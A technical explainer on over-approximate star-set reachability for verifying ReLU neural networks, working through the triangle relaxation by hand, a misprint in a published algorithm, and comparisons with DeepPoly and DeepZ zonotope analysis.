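# Over-approximate star reachability for ReLU networks: how tight the triangle relaxation is and what it costs

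## Star sets and the problem of unstable ReLU neurons

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some set. Testing cannot do this, because such a set usually holds infinitely many points and a test tries one at a time. Star reachability can provide a proof by passing the whole input set through the network, layer by layer, as a geometric object called a star set, and then checking whether the final set contains any unsafe outputs. In the exact version of the method, the work can double at each neuron. The over-approximate version, approx-star, keeps only one star per layer, which is somewhat larger than the exact set. How much larger it is, and how much memory and solving time it takes, determine which networks the method can handle.

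### Networks, input sets and unsafe outputs

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies the vector y from the previous layer by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The resulting pre-activation vector x = Wy + b has one entry for each neuron in the layer. A ReLU network then applies the activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to each entry separately, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first step is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift. Affine maps are easy to apply to whole sets, so the difficulty comes from the kink of the ReLU at zero.

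A verification problem consists of a network, a set I of inputs of interest, and an unsafe set U of outputs that must not occur. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) describe both sets by linear inequalities and check whether the reachable set, meaning all outputs the network can produce from I, intersects U. If it does not, the network is safe on I.

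ACAS Xu, for example, is a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid midair collisions. Each of its networks has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, which are scores for five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires the network to command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing in. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) defines the input set for this property with bounds such as 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 on the distance ρ to the other aircraft and |θ| ≤ 0.06 on its bearing. It defines the unsafe set with four inequalities, which hold when "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four turn advisories.

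Robustness of an image classifier can be stated as the same kind of problem. The input set contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, and an output is unsafe if some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. The unsafe set is a union of regions, one for each wrong class, and a verifier can check them one by one.

### The star set

A star set is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩ that stands for the points

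x = c + Vα, for all α with Cα ≤ d.

The vector c is the center, and the entries of α are the predicate variables. The basis matrix V has one row for each coordinate of x and one column for each predicate variable. The inequalities Cα ≤ d form the predicate P. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues) uses this definition. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) keeps it for the current version of the NNV verification tool, where c and the columns of V may also be images or videos. Any bounded convex polytope is a star with zero as c, the identity matrix as V, and the polytope's own inequalities as P.

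A small example shows what the triple is good for. Take the square −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and cut off its upper right corner with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. As a star, this input set has c = (0, 0), the identity for V, and a predicate of five inequalities:

−1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1.

Now let a layer with two neurons compute

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 3.

The layer's weight matrix W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its bias is b = (0, 3). Substituting x = c + Vα gives z = (Wc + b) + (WV)α. The new center is Wc + b = (0, 3), and the new basis matrix is WV, which here equals W. The predicate's five inequalities stay the same, because the layer changes only the point that each α maps to. The cut square becomes a slanted pentagon with corners (−2, 3), (0, 5), (1, 4), (1, 2) and (0, 1). This update takes one matrix product and one sum. If a verifier stored the polytope by its inequalities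 in x instead, it would have to compute new inequalities for the image, and Bak and colleagues note that no efficient general way to do this in high dimensions is known.

What the star does not show directly is how large or small each neuron can get. For that the verifier solves linear programs (LPs), problems that minimise or maximise a linear function under linear constraints. As Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, write it, with Vᵢ for row i of the basis matrix, neuron i has the bounds

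lᵢ = cᵢ + min Vᵢα and uᵢ = cᵢ + max Vᵢα, over all α in P.

That makes two LPs per neuron. For z₁, the solver finds that α₁ + α₂ has a minimum of −2, at α = (−1, −1), and a maximum of 1, because the cut corner excludes larger sums. For z₂, α₁ − α₂ ranges from −2 to 2, so z₂ ranges from 1 to 5.

These ranges are exact, but they contain less information than the star because they don't record which values of z₁ and z₂ can occur together. They define the rectangle −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1, 1 ≤ z₂ ≤ 5, which has an area of 12, while the pentagon inside it has an area of 7. For instance, the point (1, 5) lies in the rectangle but would require α₁ = 1.5, which violates the predicate. An analysis that passed only the ranges to the next layer would treat such points as reachable.

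Solving the LPs also takes most of the running time. Passing one star through a 300-neuron ACAS Xu network requires up to 600 LPs if the solver computes every bound. While speeding up an exact star-based tool, Bak found that these range computations took most of the remaining running time after the needless copying of sets was removed.

### Stable and unstable neurons

The bounds l and u on a neuron's pre-activation value determine how hard its ReLU is to handle. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves the star unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, so the verifier sets the neuron's entry in c and its row in V to zero. Both operations are affine, so they are exact and do not alter the predicate. In either case, the neuron is called stable. A neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u. Some inputs in the set then activate it and others do not, so no single affine map describes its behavior across the set.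 Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, make the same distinction for methods that do not use stars.

In the example, z₂ with its range [1, 5] is stable and z₁ with [−2, 1] is unstable.

Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends partly on how tight its bounds are. Suppose the first neuron had a bias of −1 rather than 0. The two LPs would then give it the range [−3, 0], and it would be stable. An analysis that used less computation by ignoring the cut corner and considering only the square −1 ≤ α₁, α₂ ≤ 1 would give [−3, 1] and would have to treat the same neuron as unstable. Loose bounds therefore overstate the range of each neuron and also increase the number of neurons that need special treatment.

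An exact analysis splits the star in two at each unstable neuron. For z₁, the split is along α₁ + α₂ = 0. One part gains the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and passes through unchanged. The other gains α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, and the ReLU sets its first coordinate to zero. Each part continues through the network as its own star, and the next unstable neuron may split both again, so a network of N neurons can produce up to 2^N stars. Over-approximation instead keeps a single star. It encloses the graph of the ReLU between l and u in a triangle and adds one predicate variable for the neuron's output. The resulting star contains both parts and some points that belong to neither.

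For 300 neurons, 2^N is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but no real analysis comes close to that number. Tran and colleagues report 421 stars for one ACAS Xu network and property. For a different network and property, Bak and colleagues counted 338,600 paths through the network, where each path is one combination of neurons switched on and off. If every neuron cut every star, nine neurons would be enough to exceed the first count and nineteen would be enough to exceed the second. The counts are this low because most neurons are stable on a small input set and many cuts leave one side empty. Large input sets can produce far more paths. On a property whose input set is the entire input space, Bak and colleagues' tool went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

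In the worst case, the search grows like 2^U, where U is the number of unstable ReLU neurons (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), so each neuron that tighter bounds make stable halves it. This difficulty is not specific to star sets. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the reachability problem is NP-complete, and that it stays NP-hard for networks with only ReLU activations. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time in the worst case.

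Growth is much milder with over-approximation. For a network with N neurons, Tran and colleagues bound the size of the final star by N + m₀ predicate variables and 3N + n₀ constraints, where m₀ and n₀ are the numbers in the input star. An ACAS Xu network with a simple range on each of its five inputs therefore needs at most 305 variables and 910 constraints. The same linear bound is less reassuring for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, because each later LP has to include all the variables accumulated so far.

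### Soundness, completeness and the verdict "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. Approx-star is sound by induction over the layers. Suppose the star at one layer contains every value the network can produce there. The next affine step is exact, and the triangle contains the whole graph of the ReLU, so the star at the next layer also contains every value the network can produce. The final star therefore contains every possible output, and if it does not intersect the unsafe set, no output is unsafe.

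A verifier is complete if it also settles every property, given enough time. According to Le and colleagues, a complete verifier ends with either a proof or a counterexample, an input on which the network violates the property. Exact star analysis is sound and complete. Approx-star is sound but incomplete, because it cannot settle a property when its final star intersects the unsafe set.

Suppose a network has one output, its true values fill the interval [0, 1], and the over-approximation gives [0, 1.5].

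- If outputs of 2 or more are unsafe, the enlarged interval stays clear of them and the property holds.
- If outputs of 1.2 or more are unsafe, the property is true, but the enlarged interval overlaps the unsafe region.
- If outputs of 0.8 or more are unsafe, the property is false, and again there is an overlap.

The verifier has only the interval [0, 1.5]. It finds overlaps at 1.2 and 0.8, but the interval doesn't show that one comes from the network and the other from the enlargement, so the verifier must return "unknown" both times. NNV's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, gives the same rule: an overlap means "unsafe" after an exact analysis and "unknown" after an approximate one. To show that a property fails, a tool needs an actual bad input, which it can look for by other means. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural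 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that NNV runs the network on a number of sample inputs before it computes any reachable set.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound. The scoring rules that Kaulen and colleagues report account for this by giving 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown" or a timeout. A wrong answer loses 150 points. A complete verifier that runs out of time therefore scores no better than an incomplete one that gives up in a second.

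Sound methods differ in how often they return "unknown", and the differences can be large. Tumlin and colleagues let the weights of one layer in a handwritten-digit classifier vary by 0.2%, roughly the rounding error of storing them in 8 bits. Their star-based analysis proved 69 of 100 images safe, while an earlier sound method proved 13. Each method returned "unknown" for the rest.

Such counts are harder to interpret when the network may violate some of the properties. Bak and colleagues ran NNV's approx-star on 180 ACAS Xu problems, and it proved 68. Some of the remaining 112 properties are false, and on those an over-approximation can only answer "unknown", however tight it is. The others are true, but the enlarged star was too coarse to prove them.

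## Relaxing one neuron: the triangle step worked by hand

Approx-star processes a layer one neuron at a time. For each neuron, a short routine takes a star and returns a star in which that neuron has passed through its ReLU. Tran and colleagues published the routine in 2019, and VeriVITAL's *NNV* toolbox still offers the method as the option approx-star. In a ReLU network, this routine causes all of the method's imprecision and all of the star's growth, because the affine maps between ReLU layers are exact and leave the predicate unchanged.

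### The step for one neuron

Suppose that a layer's affine map has already produced the star ⟨c, V, P⟩. Before its ReLU, neuron i has the value xᵢ = cᵢ + Vᵢα. The routine solves two LPs to find the range [l, u] of xᵢ. If the neuron is stable, the update is exact, as before: the star stays the same for l ≥ 0, and cᵢ and Vᵢ become zero for u ≤ 0. If the neuron is unstable, the routine adds a predicate variable β for its output and confines β with three constraints:

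β ≥ 0, β ≥ xᵢ and β ≤ u(xᵢ − l)/(u − l).

With xᵢ on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical one, they cut out a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU itself. The upper side is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. A predicate can only contain predicate variables, so the routine replaces xᵢ with cᵢ + Vᵢα and moves the constants to the right:

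| Side of the triangle | Constraint in the predicate |
|---|---|
| β ≥ 0 | −β ≤ 0 |
| β ≥ xᵢ | Vᵢα − β ≤ −cᵢ |
| β ≤ u(xᵢ − l)/(u − l) | β − (u/(u − l))Vᵢα ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l) |

The star now has a new variable, β, but none of its coordinates uses it yet. The routine therefore sets cᵢ and Vᵢ to zero, as it does for an inactive neuron, and appends a column to V with a 1 in row i and zeros elsewhere. Coordinate i now equals β. All other coordinates, including those of neurons not yet processed, remain the same functions of the predicate variables.

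For the step to be sound, the new star must contain every point that the ReLU can produce from the old one. Take any α that satisfies P, and choose the true output β = max(0, xᵢ). The first two constraints hold because a maximum is at least as large as either of its arguments. For the third, suppose first that xᵢ ≤ 0. Then β = 0, and the upper side is at least 0 because xᵢ ≥ l. If instead xᵢ > 0, then β = xᵢ, and the distance from β to the upper side is

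u(xᵢ − l)/(u − l) − xᵢ = −l(u − xᵢ)/(u − l).

This is also at least 0, since l < 0 and xᵢ ≤ u. So (α, β) satisfies the new predicate and maps to the old point with xᵢ replaced by max(0, xᵢ).

The proof assumes only l ≤ xᵢ ≤ u, so the step stays sound when the bounds are wider than the true range, but it loses precision. The triangle's area is −lu/2, so doubling both bounds quadruples it.

The same argument shows that every α in P has at least one β that satisfies the new constraints, so these constraints never exclude an α. The ranges of the other neurons in the layer therefore stay the same. The routine can process those neurons in any order, and a verifier can compute all their bounds in parallel before it adds the first triangle.

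For a single neuron, no smaller convex set would be sound, because any convex set that contains the ReLU's graph contains the points (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and therefore the whole triangle with those corners. Antal and colleagues prove the general result for piecewise linear functions.

### A network with one input and two hidden neurons

Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1. It computes

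h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1),

and from these the outputs

y₁ = h₁ − h₂/2 + 1/2 and y₂ = h₁.

The input star has one variable, with x = α and −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. After the first affine map, the two hidden neurons have values α and α + 1, so c = (0, 1) and both rows of V are 1.

The first neuron has the range [−1, 1] and is unstable. Putting c₁ = 0, V₁ = 1, l = −1 and u = 1 into the table gives

−β ≤ 0, α − β ≤ 0 and β − α/2 ≤ 1/2.

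The second neuron has the range [0, 2]. It is stable, and the routine leaves it alone. The star for the hidden layer is therefore (β, α + 1), and the output layer turns it into

y₁ = β − (α + 1)/2 + 1/2 = β − α/2 and y₂ = β.

To find the output ranges, a verifier would use a solver for four LPs. Here they are easy to solve by hand, because the predicate describes a triangle, and a linear function on a triangle takes its smallest and largest values at corners.

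| Corner (α, β) | y₁ = β − α/2 | y₂ = β |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

So y₁ ranges over [0, 0.5] and y₂ over [0, 1]. Both ranges are exact, because the network computes y₁ = |x|/2 and y₂ = max(0, x), which can be checked by taking x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately. DeepPoly and zonotope analysis need less computation, but each gives too wide a range for at least one output.

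The result depends on tight bounds for the first neuron. With [−2, 2] in place of [−1, 1], the upper constraint would be β ≤ (α + 2)/2. The largest possible y₁ would then be 1, twice the true maximum, and y₂ could reach 1.5.

### What the output star can and cannot prove

The star gives the exact range of each output coordinate, but it also contains points the network cannot produce. As x rises from −1 to 0, the real output moves along a straight line from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0), and as x rises to 1, it moves along another line to (0.5, 1). The network can produce only the points on these two segments, while the star is the whole triangle with their three endpoints as corners.

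Suppose an output is unsafe if y₂ ≥ 2y₁ + 0.1. In terms of the predicate variables, y₂ − 2y₁ is β − 2β + α = α − β. The constraint β ≥ α keeps this at or below 0, so the star does not intersect the unsafe set and the property holds. The two output ranges alone would not prove this, because they allow y₁ = 0 together with y₂ = 1.

Suppose an output is unsafe if y₂ ≥ 0.2 and y₂ ≤ y₁. The real network never produces an unsafe output, because y₂ is twice y₁ whenever y₂ is positive. The verifier adds the two unsafe inequalities to the star's predicate and uses an LP solver to check whether any point remains. The first inequality becomes β ≥ 0.2, and the second, β ≤ β − α/2, simplifies to α ≤ 0. For an input at or below zero the true β is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to (α + 1)/2. The point α = 0, β = 0.5 therefore satisfies all the constraints and gives the output (0.5, 0.5), while the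 real output for x = 0 is (0, 0). Since the star contains an unsafe point, the verifier returns "unknown".

An exact analysis would settle the question with one split, at α = 0. On the part with α ≤ 0, β is 0. On the part with α ≥ 0, β = α, so the only point that also satisfies α ≤ 0 has β = 0. Neither part therefore contains a point with both α ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0.2.

The star fails here because the unsafe set is defined by two inequalities. On this network, the star's triangle is the smallest convex set containing the real outputs, so it is enough to prove any true property whose unsafe set is a single half-space. But specifications with several inequalities are common (the ACAS Xu property about an aircraft straight ahead has four), and the triangle fits this tightly because the network has only one input and one unstable neuron. In larger networks, the star can fail even on a single inequality.

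### A misprint in the published algorithm

Anyone who implements the step from the 2019 paper should be careful with line 18 of its Algorithm 3.2. This line contains the third constraint, and as its right-hand side it prints

(ul/(u − l)) × (1 − cᵢ)

where the correct value is u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l). A comment on the same line states the inequality β ≤ u(xᵢ − l)/(u − l) correctly, as does the paper's main text. The mistake is only in the rearranged version.

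In the small network, the correct right-hand side is 1/2 and the printed one is −1/2. With the printed value, the constraint becomes β ≤ (α − 1)/2. This contradicts β ≥ 0 except at α = 1, where it requires β ≤ 0 while the predicate also requires β ≥ 1. No pair (α, β) satisfies the predicate, so the star is empty. The same thing happens at every unstable neuron with cᵢ = 0. An empty star does not intersect any unsafe set, so a verifier that followed the printed line could report false properties as proved.

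*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, a later paper by Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), confirms the correct formula with a worked example. It relaxes a pixel with the value −1 + α and the range [−3, 1], and gets the upper constraint β ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α. The correct formula gives the same constant, 1 × (−1 + 3)/4 = 0.5, while the printed one gives −1.5 and another empty set. A quick test for any implementation is whether the upper bound on β equals 0 at xᵢ = l and u at xᵢ = u.

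### How β stays tied to the inputs

A simpler analysis could record only that h₁ lies in [0, 1] and treat it as a new variable β, independent of α. In the small network, y₁ = β − α/2 would then combine any β in [0, 1] with any α in [−1, 1], giving a range of [−0.5, 1.5], four times as wide as the range from the star. For example, this analysis would allow β = 0 with α = 1, although the neuron outputs 1 when its input is 1.

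In the star, α also doesn't fully determine β, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5 when α = 0. But the predicate keeps the constraints β ≥ α and β ≤ (α + 1)/2, and every later LP includes them.

Suppose the next layer has a ReLU neuron with input y₂ − 2y₁. In the star, this input equals α − β, which ranges over [−1, 0], so the neuron is stable, outputs zero, and needs no triangle. An analysis that kept only the ranges of y₁ and y₂ would get [−1, 1] and would have to relax the neuron.

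Suppose the same layer has a second neuron with the pre-activation value y₁ − 1/4. This one ranges over [−1/4, 1/4], so it is unstable and gets a variable γ with

γ ≥ 0, γ ≥ β − α/2 − 1/4 and γ ≤ (β − α/2)/2.

The constraints on γ contain both α and β. In an LP for a later neuron, γ can be large only if β − α/2 is large enough, which in turn restricts α. Such constraints link the output of a deep neuron to the inputs through all the triangles in between.

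### Counting variables and constraints

Each unstable neuron adds one predicate variable and three constraints, and stable neurons add neither. If the input star has m₀ variables and n₀ constraints, and U neurons are unstable, the final star has m₀ + U variables and n₀ + 3U constraints. The extended network above starts with one variable and two constraints and has two unstable neurons, so its final star has three variables and eight constraints. Tran and colleagues' worst-case bound assumes that every neuron is unstable.

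The basis matrix also gains one column per unstable neuron. The method never removes a variable, so each later affine map must multiply every existing column, which is why memory and solving time become a problem in large image classifiers.

The LPs for a layer can be a little smaller than the full star. They need the variables from all earlier layers, but they can leave out those just added for the current layer, because these do not affect the ranges of that layer's neurons.

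### The triangle and the LP relaxation

The triangle relaxation is older than star-based verification. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced it to give a verifier a linear approximation of the whole network, and also used LPs to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. Many papers call the relaxation the Planet relaxation.

Another route leads to the same triangle. A mixed-integer program, which is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers, can describe an unstable ReLU exactly with a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

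β ≥ 0, β ≥ x, β ≤ us and β ≤ x − l(1 − s).

These inequalities force β = x when s = 1 and β = 0 when s = 0. Letting s take any value between 0 and 1 turns the program into an ordinary LP. The third inequality then requires s ≥ β/u, and the fourth requires s ≤ (x − l − β)/(−l). A suitable s exists only if β/u ≤ (x − l − β)/(−l), which rearranges to β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) state this equivalence in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* and add that solving the LPs takes too much computation to scale in practice.

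Approx-star solves this LP relaxation in its most precise form, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) call LP-ALL in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The LP's variables are each neuron's values before and after the ReLU, and its constraints are an equation for each affine step and a triangle for each unstable neuron. LP-ALL minimises and maximises every neuron's pre-activation value, layer by layer, to get l and u. It then solves one LP for each wrong class to find the smallest possible lead of the correct class over it.

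A star contains the same information with fewer variables, because writing each pre-activation value as cᵢ + Vᵢα eliminates the equations. In the first layer, both methods optimise the same functions over the same input set, so they find the same bounds and build the same triangles. The LPs for the second layer therefore also have the same solutions. Repeating this argument up to the output shows that approx-star and LP-ALL compute the same ranges and the same margins between classes. This holds only if the verifier solves both LPs for each neuron whose triangle depends on them. If it uses wider bounds that are faster to compute, its triangles grow and the result can be weaker than LP-ALL's.

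The equivalence means that experiments with LP-ALL also measure the precision of approx-star, and that approx-star has the same difficulty scaling to large networks. Practical networks can have millions of neurons, and Salman and colleagues spread their LPs over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. They also point out that the triangle is optimal only for one activation at a time, so the combined LP need not be the tightest convex description of the network.

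Because the finished star represents the output set, a user can check a second property on the same inputs by intersecting the star with another unsafe set, without analysing the layers again.

### Other activation functions

The routine hardly changes for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope a instead of setting them to zero. Its graph also has one kink, so the smallest convex set around it is again a triangle:

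β ≥ ax, β ≥ x and β ≤ ((u − al)x + (a − 1)ul)/(u − l).

For a = 0 this is the ReLU triangle. For a = 0.1 and the range [−1, 1], the upper side is β ≤ 0.55x + 0.45. The gap at x = 0 is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the ReLU.

Antal and colleagues extend the method to any activation function made of n straight pieces. They use the smallest convex polygon around the end points of the pieces within [l, u], which adds one new variable and at most 2n constraints. They also allow neurons that lack a finite lower or upper bound. For a ReLU with no lower bound, the sloping upper side flattens to β ≤ u, and with no upper bound it becomes β ≤ x − l.

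Smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh are harder, because no finite number of straight sides can match a curve exactly. Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, use three constraints when the range lies on one side of zero: the chord between the two end points and the tangents at those points. When the range includes zero on the inside, the function bends both ways and they use four. In their worked example, a tanh neuron with the range [−1, 1] gets approximately

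0.42x − 0.34 ≤ β ≤ 0.42x + 0.34 and 0.85x − 0.09 ≤ β ≤ 0.85x + 0.09.

At x = 0, the first pair of constraints alone would confine β to an interval of width 0.68. The second pair reduces the width to about 0.18 but adds two more constraints to every later LP.

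## One small network under star, DeepPoly and zonotope analysis

The ReLU triangle has two lower sides, β ≥ 0 and β ≥ x. Approx-star needs an LP solver because either side, or a mixture of the two, can limit an output. DeepPoly and zonotope analysis keep only one lower line for each neuron, so they don't need LPs but lose precision. All three methods use the same upper line, so on the small network with hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), every difference between their results comes from the lower line for h₁.

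### DeepPoly and back-substitution

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly. It is mathematically identical to CROWN, an analysis that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, point out. For an unstable neuron with input x, output h and range [l, u], DeepPoly uses the two constraints

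λx ≤ h ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), where λ is 0 or 1.

If the lower line has slope 0, the region between the lines is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u) and area u(u − l)/2. If it has slope 1, the corners are (l, l), (l, 0) and (u, u), and the area is −l(u − l)/2. DeepPoly takes the smaller region, so it uses slope 0 if u ≤ −l and slope 1 otherwise. Stable neurons need no approximation.

For the range [−1, 1], DeepPoly's region is twice as large as the star's triangle. For [−0.1, 1] it is only 10% larger, because the ReLU is then close to the line h = x.

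With slope 1, the region contains negative values of h, although a ReLU never outputs one. Singh and colleagues still set the neuron's lower bound to l rather than 0, because their method requires each neuron's interval to contain every value that its two lines allow.

DeepPoly bounds an output by back-substitution. The verifier writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. For an upper bound, it does the opposite. It then substitutes the affine map of the previous layer and repeats these steps until only the inputs remain. Over a box of inputs, a linear function takes its smallest value at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one.

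In the small network, h₂ is stable and equals x + 1, so

y₁ = h₁ − h₂/2 + 1/2 = h₁ − x/2 and y₂ = h₁.

The range of h₁'s input is [−1, 1]. The two areas are equal, and DeepPoly's rule gives slope 0. Its lines are 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, and substituting them gives

−x/2 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1/2 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2.

For x between −1 and 1, this puts y₁ in [−0.5, 0.5] and y₂ in [0, 1]. With slope 1, the lower bounds would become x/2 for y₁ and x for y₂. The range for y₁ would stay the same, and the range for y₂ would grow to [−1, 1]. The network's true ranges are [0, 0.5] and [0, 1], so both slopes allow negative values of y₁ that the network cannot produce. The lower bound on y₁ reaches −0.5 at x = 1 with slope 0 and at x = −1 with slope 1.

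The upper bound on y₁ improves to 0.5 because the verifier continues the substitution to the input, where h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 contributes x/2, h₂ contributes −x/2, and the two cancel. If the verifier stopped at the hidden layer and inserted that layer's intervals, the range of y₁ would again be [−0.5, 1.5], as it was when β was independent of α.

Singh and colleagues show a similar effect on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. DeepPoly bounds the network's outputs to [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that the first output is always larger. Back-substituting the difference between the outputs gives [1, 4], which does prove it. An approx-star would give the same ranges for every neuron and for the difference, so the triangle's second lower side does not tighten these bounds.

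Keeping both lower sides in back-substitution would be impractical. Each neuron with a positive coefficient could be replaced by either of two lines, so an expression with p such neurons would have 2^p lower bounds after a single substitution, or about 10¹⁵ for p = 50. A star avoids this growth because it stores the sides as constraints instead of enumerating the combinations, and an LP solver finds the best one.

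### The DeepZ zonotope step

A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are −1 ≤ εᵢ ≤ 1 on its variables. Each neuron has the form

c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₘεₘ,

and its range is c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|. No LP is necessary, since the variables do not restrict one another. The columns of the basis matrix are the zonotope's generators.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, developed a ReLU step for zonotopes and built it into the verifier DeepZ. For an unstable neuron, the step adds one variable ε and sets

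h = λx + μ + με, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

As ε goes from −1 to 1, h rises from λx to λx + 2μ, which equals u(x − l)/(u − l). The step encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram that shares its upper side with the star's triangle. The lower side is parallel to the upper one and passes through the origin.

A zonotope could also use a parallelogram with another slope between 0 and 1. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues calculate the area for each slope and prove that u/(u − l) minimizes it. That minimum area is −ul, twice the area of the triangle. DeepPoly's region is never larger than this parallelogram and is usually smaller. But neither region contains the other, and area is a poor guide to which method gives better output ranges.

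For the small network, x = ε₁, λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4, so

h₁ = ε₁/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4 and h₂ = ε₁ + 1.

The two ε₁ terms in y₁ = h₁ − x/2 cancel, leaving 1/4 + ε₂/4, which has the range [0, 0.5]. The ε₁ term remains in y₂ = h₁, so its range is 1/4 ± 3/4, or [−0.5, 1].

| Analysis | Lower constraint on h₁ | Range of y₁ | Range of y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx-star | h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
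| DeepPoly, slope 0 | h₁ ≥ 0 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| DeepPoly, slope 1 | h₁ ≥ x | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 1] |
| DeepZ | h₁ ≥ x/2 | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |

DeepZ is exact for y₁ but too wide for y₂, while DeepPoly with slope 0 is exact for y₂ but too wide for y₁. If values of y₁ below −0.1 were unsafe, DeepZ could prove the network safe and DeepPoly could not. If values of y₂ below −0.1 were unsafe instead, DeepPoly could prove it safe and DeepZ could not.

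Intersecting the ranges from both analyses would give the exact range of each output here, but it would still miss relations between the outputs, such as y₂ < 2y₁ + 0.1, which approx-star proved earlier. Proving this by back-substitution requires an upper bound below 0.1 on y₂ − 2y₁ = x − h₁. DeepPoly's line h₁ ≥ 0 gives a bound of 1 and DeepZ's line h₁ ≥ x/2 gives 0.5, so both are too large. The line h₁ ≥ x gives 0, which is exact, but DeepPoly's area rule does not select it.

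### Why approx-star is never looser than DeepPoly

Tran and colleagues explain the star's advantage by drawing each method's region for one neuron, with the same range for all three. The star's triangle lies inside the other two regions. But in a deep network the methods can compute different ranges for the same neuron, so a full comparison needs an induction over the layers.

Each analysis constrains the values of all neurons up to a given layer. The claim is that DeepPoly allows every assignment of values that the star allows.

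If the input set is a box, both methods start from that box. If it has further constraints, like the square with a cut corner, DeepPoly starts from a box around it, which also contains points outside the input set. The claim therefore holds before the first layer.

Now suppose it holds up to some layer. Both methods represent the next affine map exactly, so DeepPoly still allows every assignment that the star allows. The star's two LPs give the exact range [l, u] of a neuron over the star's assignments, and DeepPoly's interval [L, U] covers all of DeepPoly's assignments, so [l, u] lies inside [L, U].

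DeepPoly's region over [L, U] is convex and contains the graph of the ReLU over that interval, including the part over [l, u]. The star's triangle is the smallest convex set containing that part, so it lies inside DeepPoly's region. If the neuron is stable in the star, that part is a straight segment and the same argument applies. The claim therefore also holds after the ReLU, and repeating the argument shows that it holds at the output.

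The proof doesn't use the slope of DeepPoly's lower line, so it also holds for DeepZ's parallelogram and for any other method that encloses each ReLU in a convex region based on that neuron's range. It also shows that a smaller input set never gives a wider range in approx-star.

With DeepPoly, however, shrinking the input set can loosen the bounds. If the inputs of the small network are restricted to −0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1, then u is larger than −l, so the area rule switches to slope 1 and the lower bound on y₂ falls from 0 to −0.9.

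The guarantee depends on [l, u] lying inside [L, U]. It no longer holds if the star's bounds come from a faster estimate that can be wider than DeepPoly's interval. With the loose range [−2, 2] for the first neuron of the small network, the star's upper bound on y₂ was 1.5, while DeepPoly's bound with the correct range [−1, 1] is 1. A zonotope estimate can also be wider than DeepPoly's, as the range of y₂ in the table shows. To solve fewer LPs and keep the guarantee, a verifier can use DeepPoly's own intervals for the star's triangles. The induction still works because a triangle over [L, U] also lies inside DeepPoly's region over [L, U].

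### Back-substitution as an exact LP solution

All of DeepPoly's imprecision comes from having only two lines per neuron. Given those lines, an LP solver would do no better than back-substitution. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) state in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that the two methods compute the same bound "under mild conditions".

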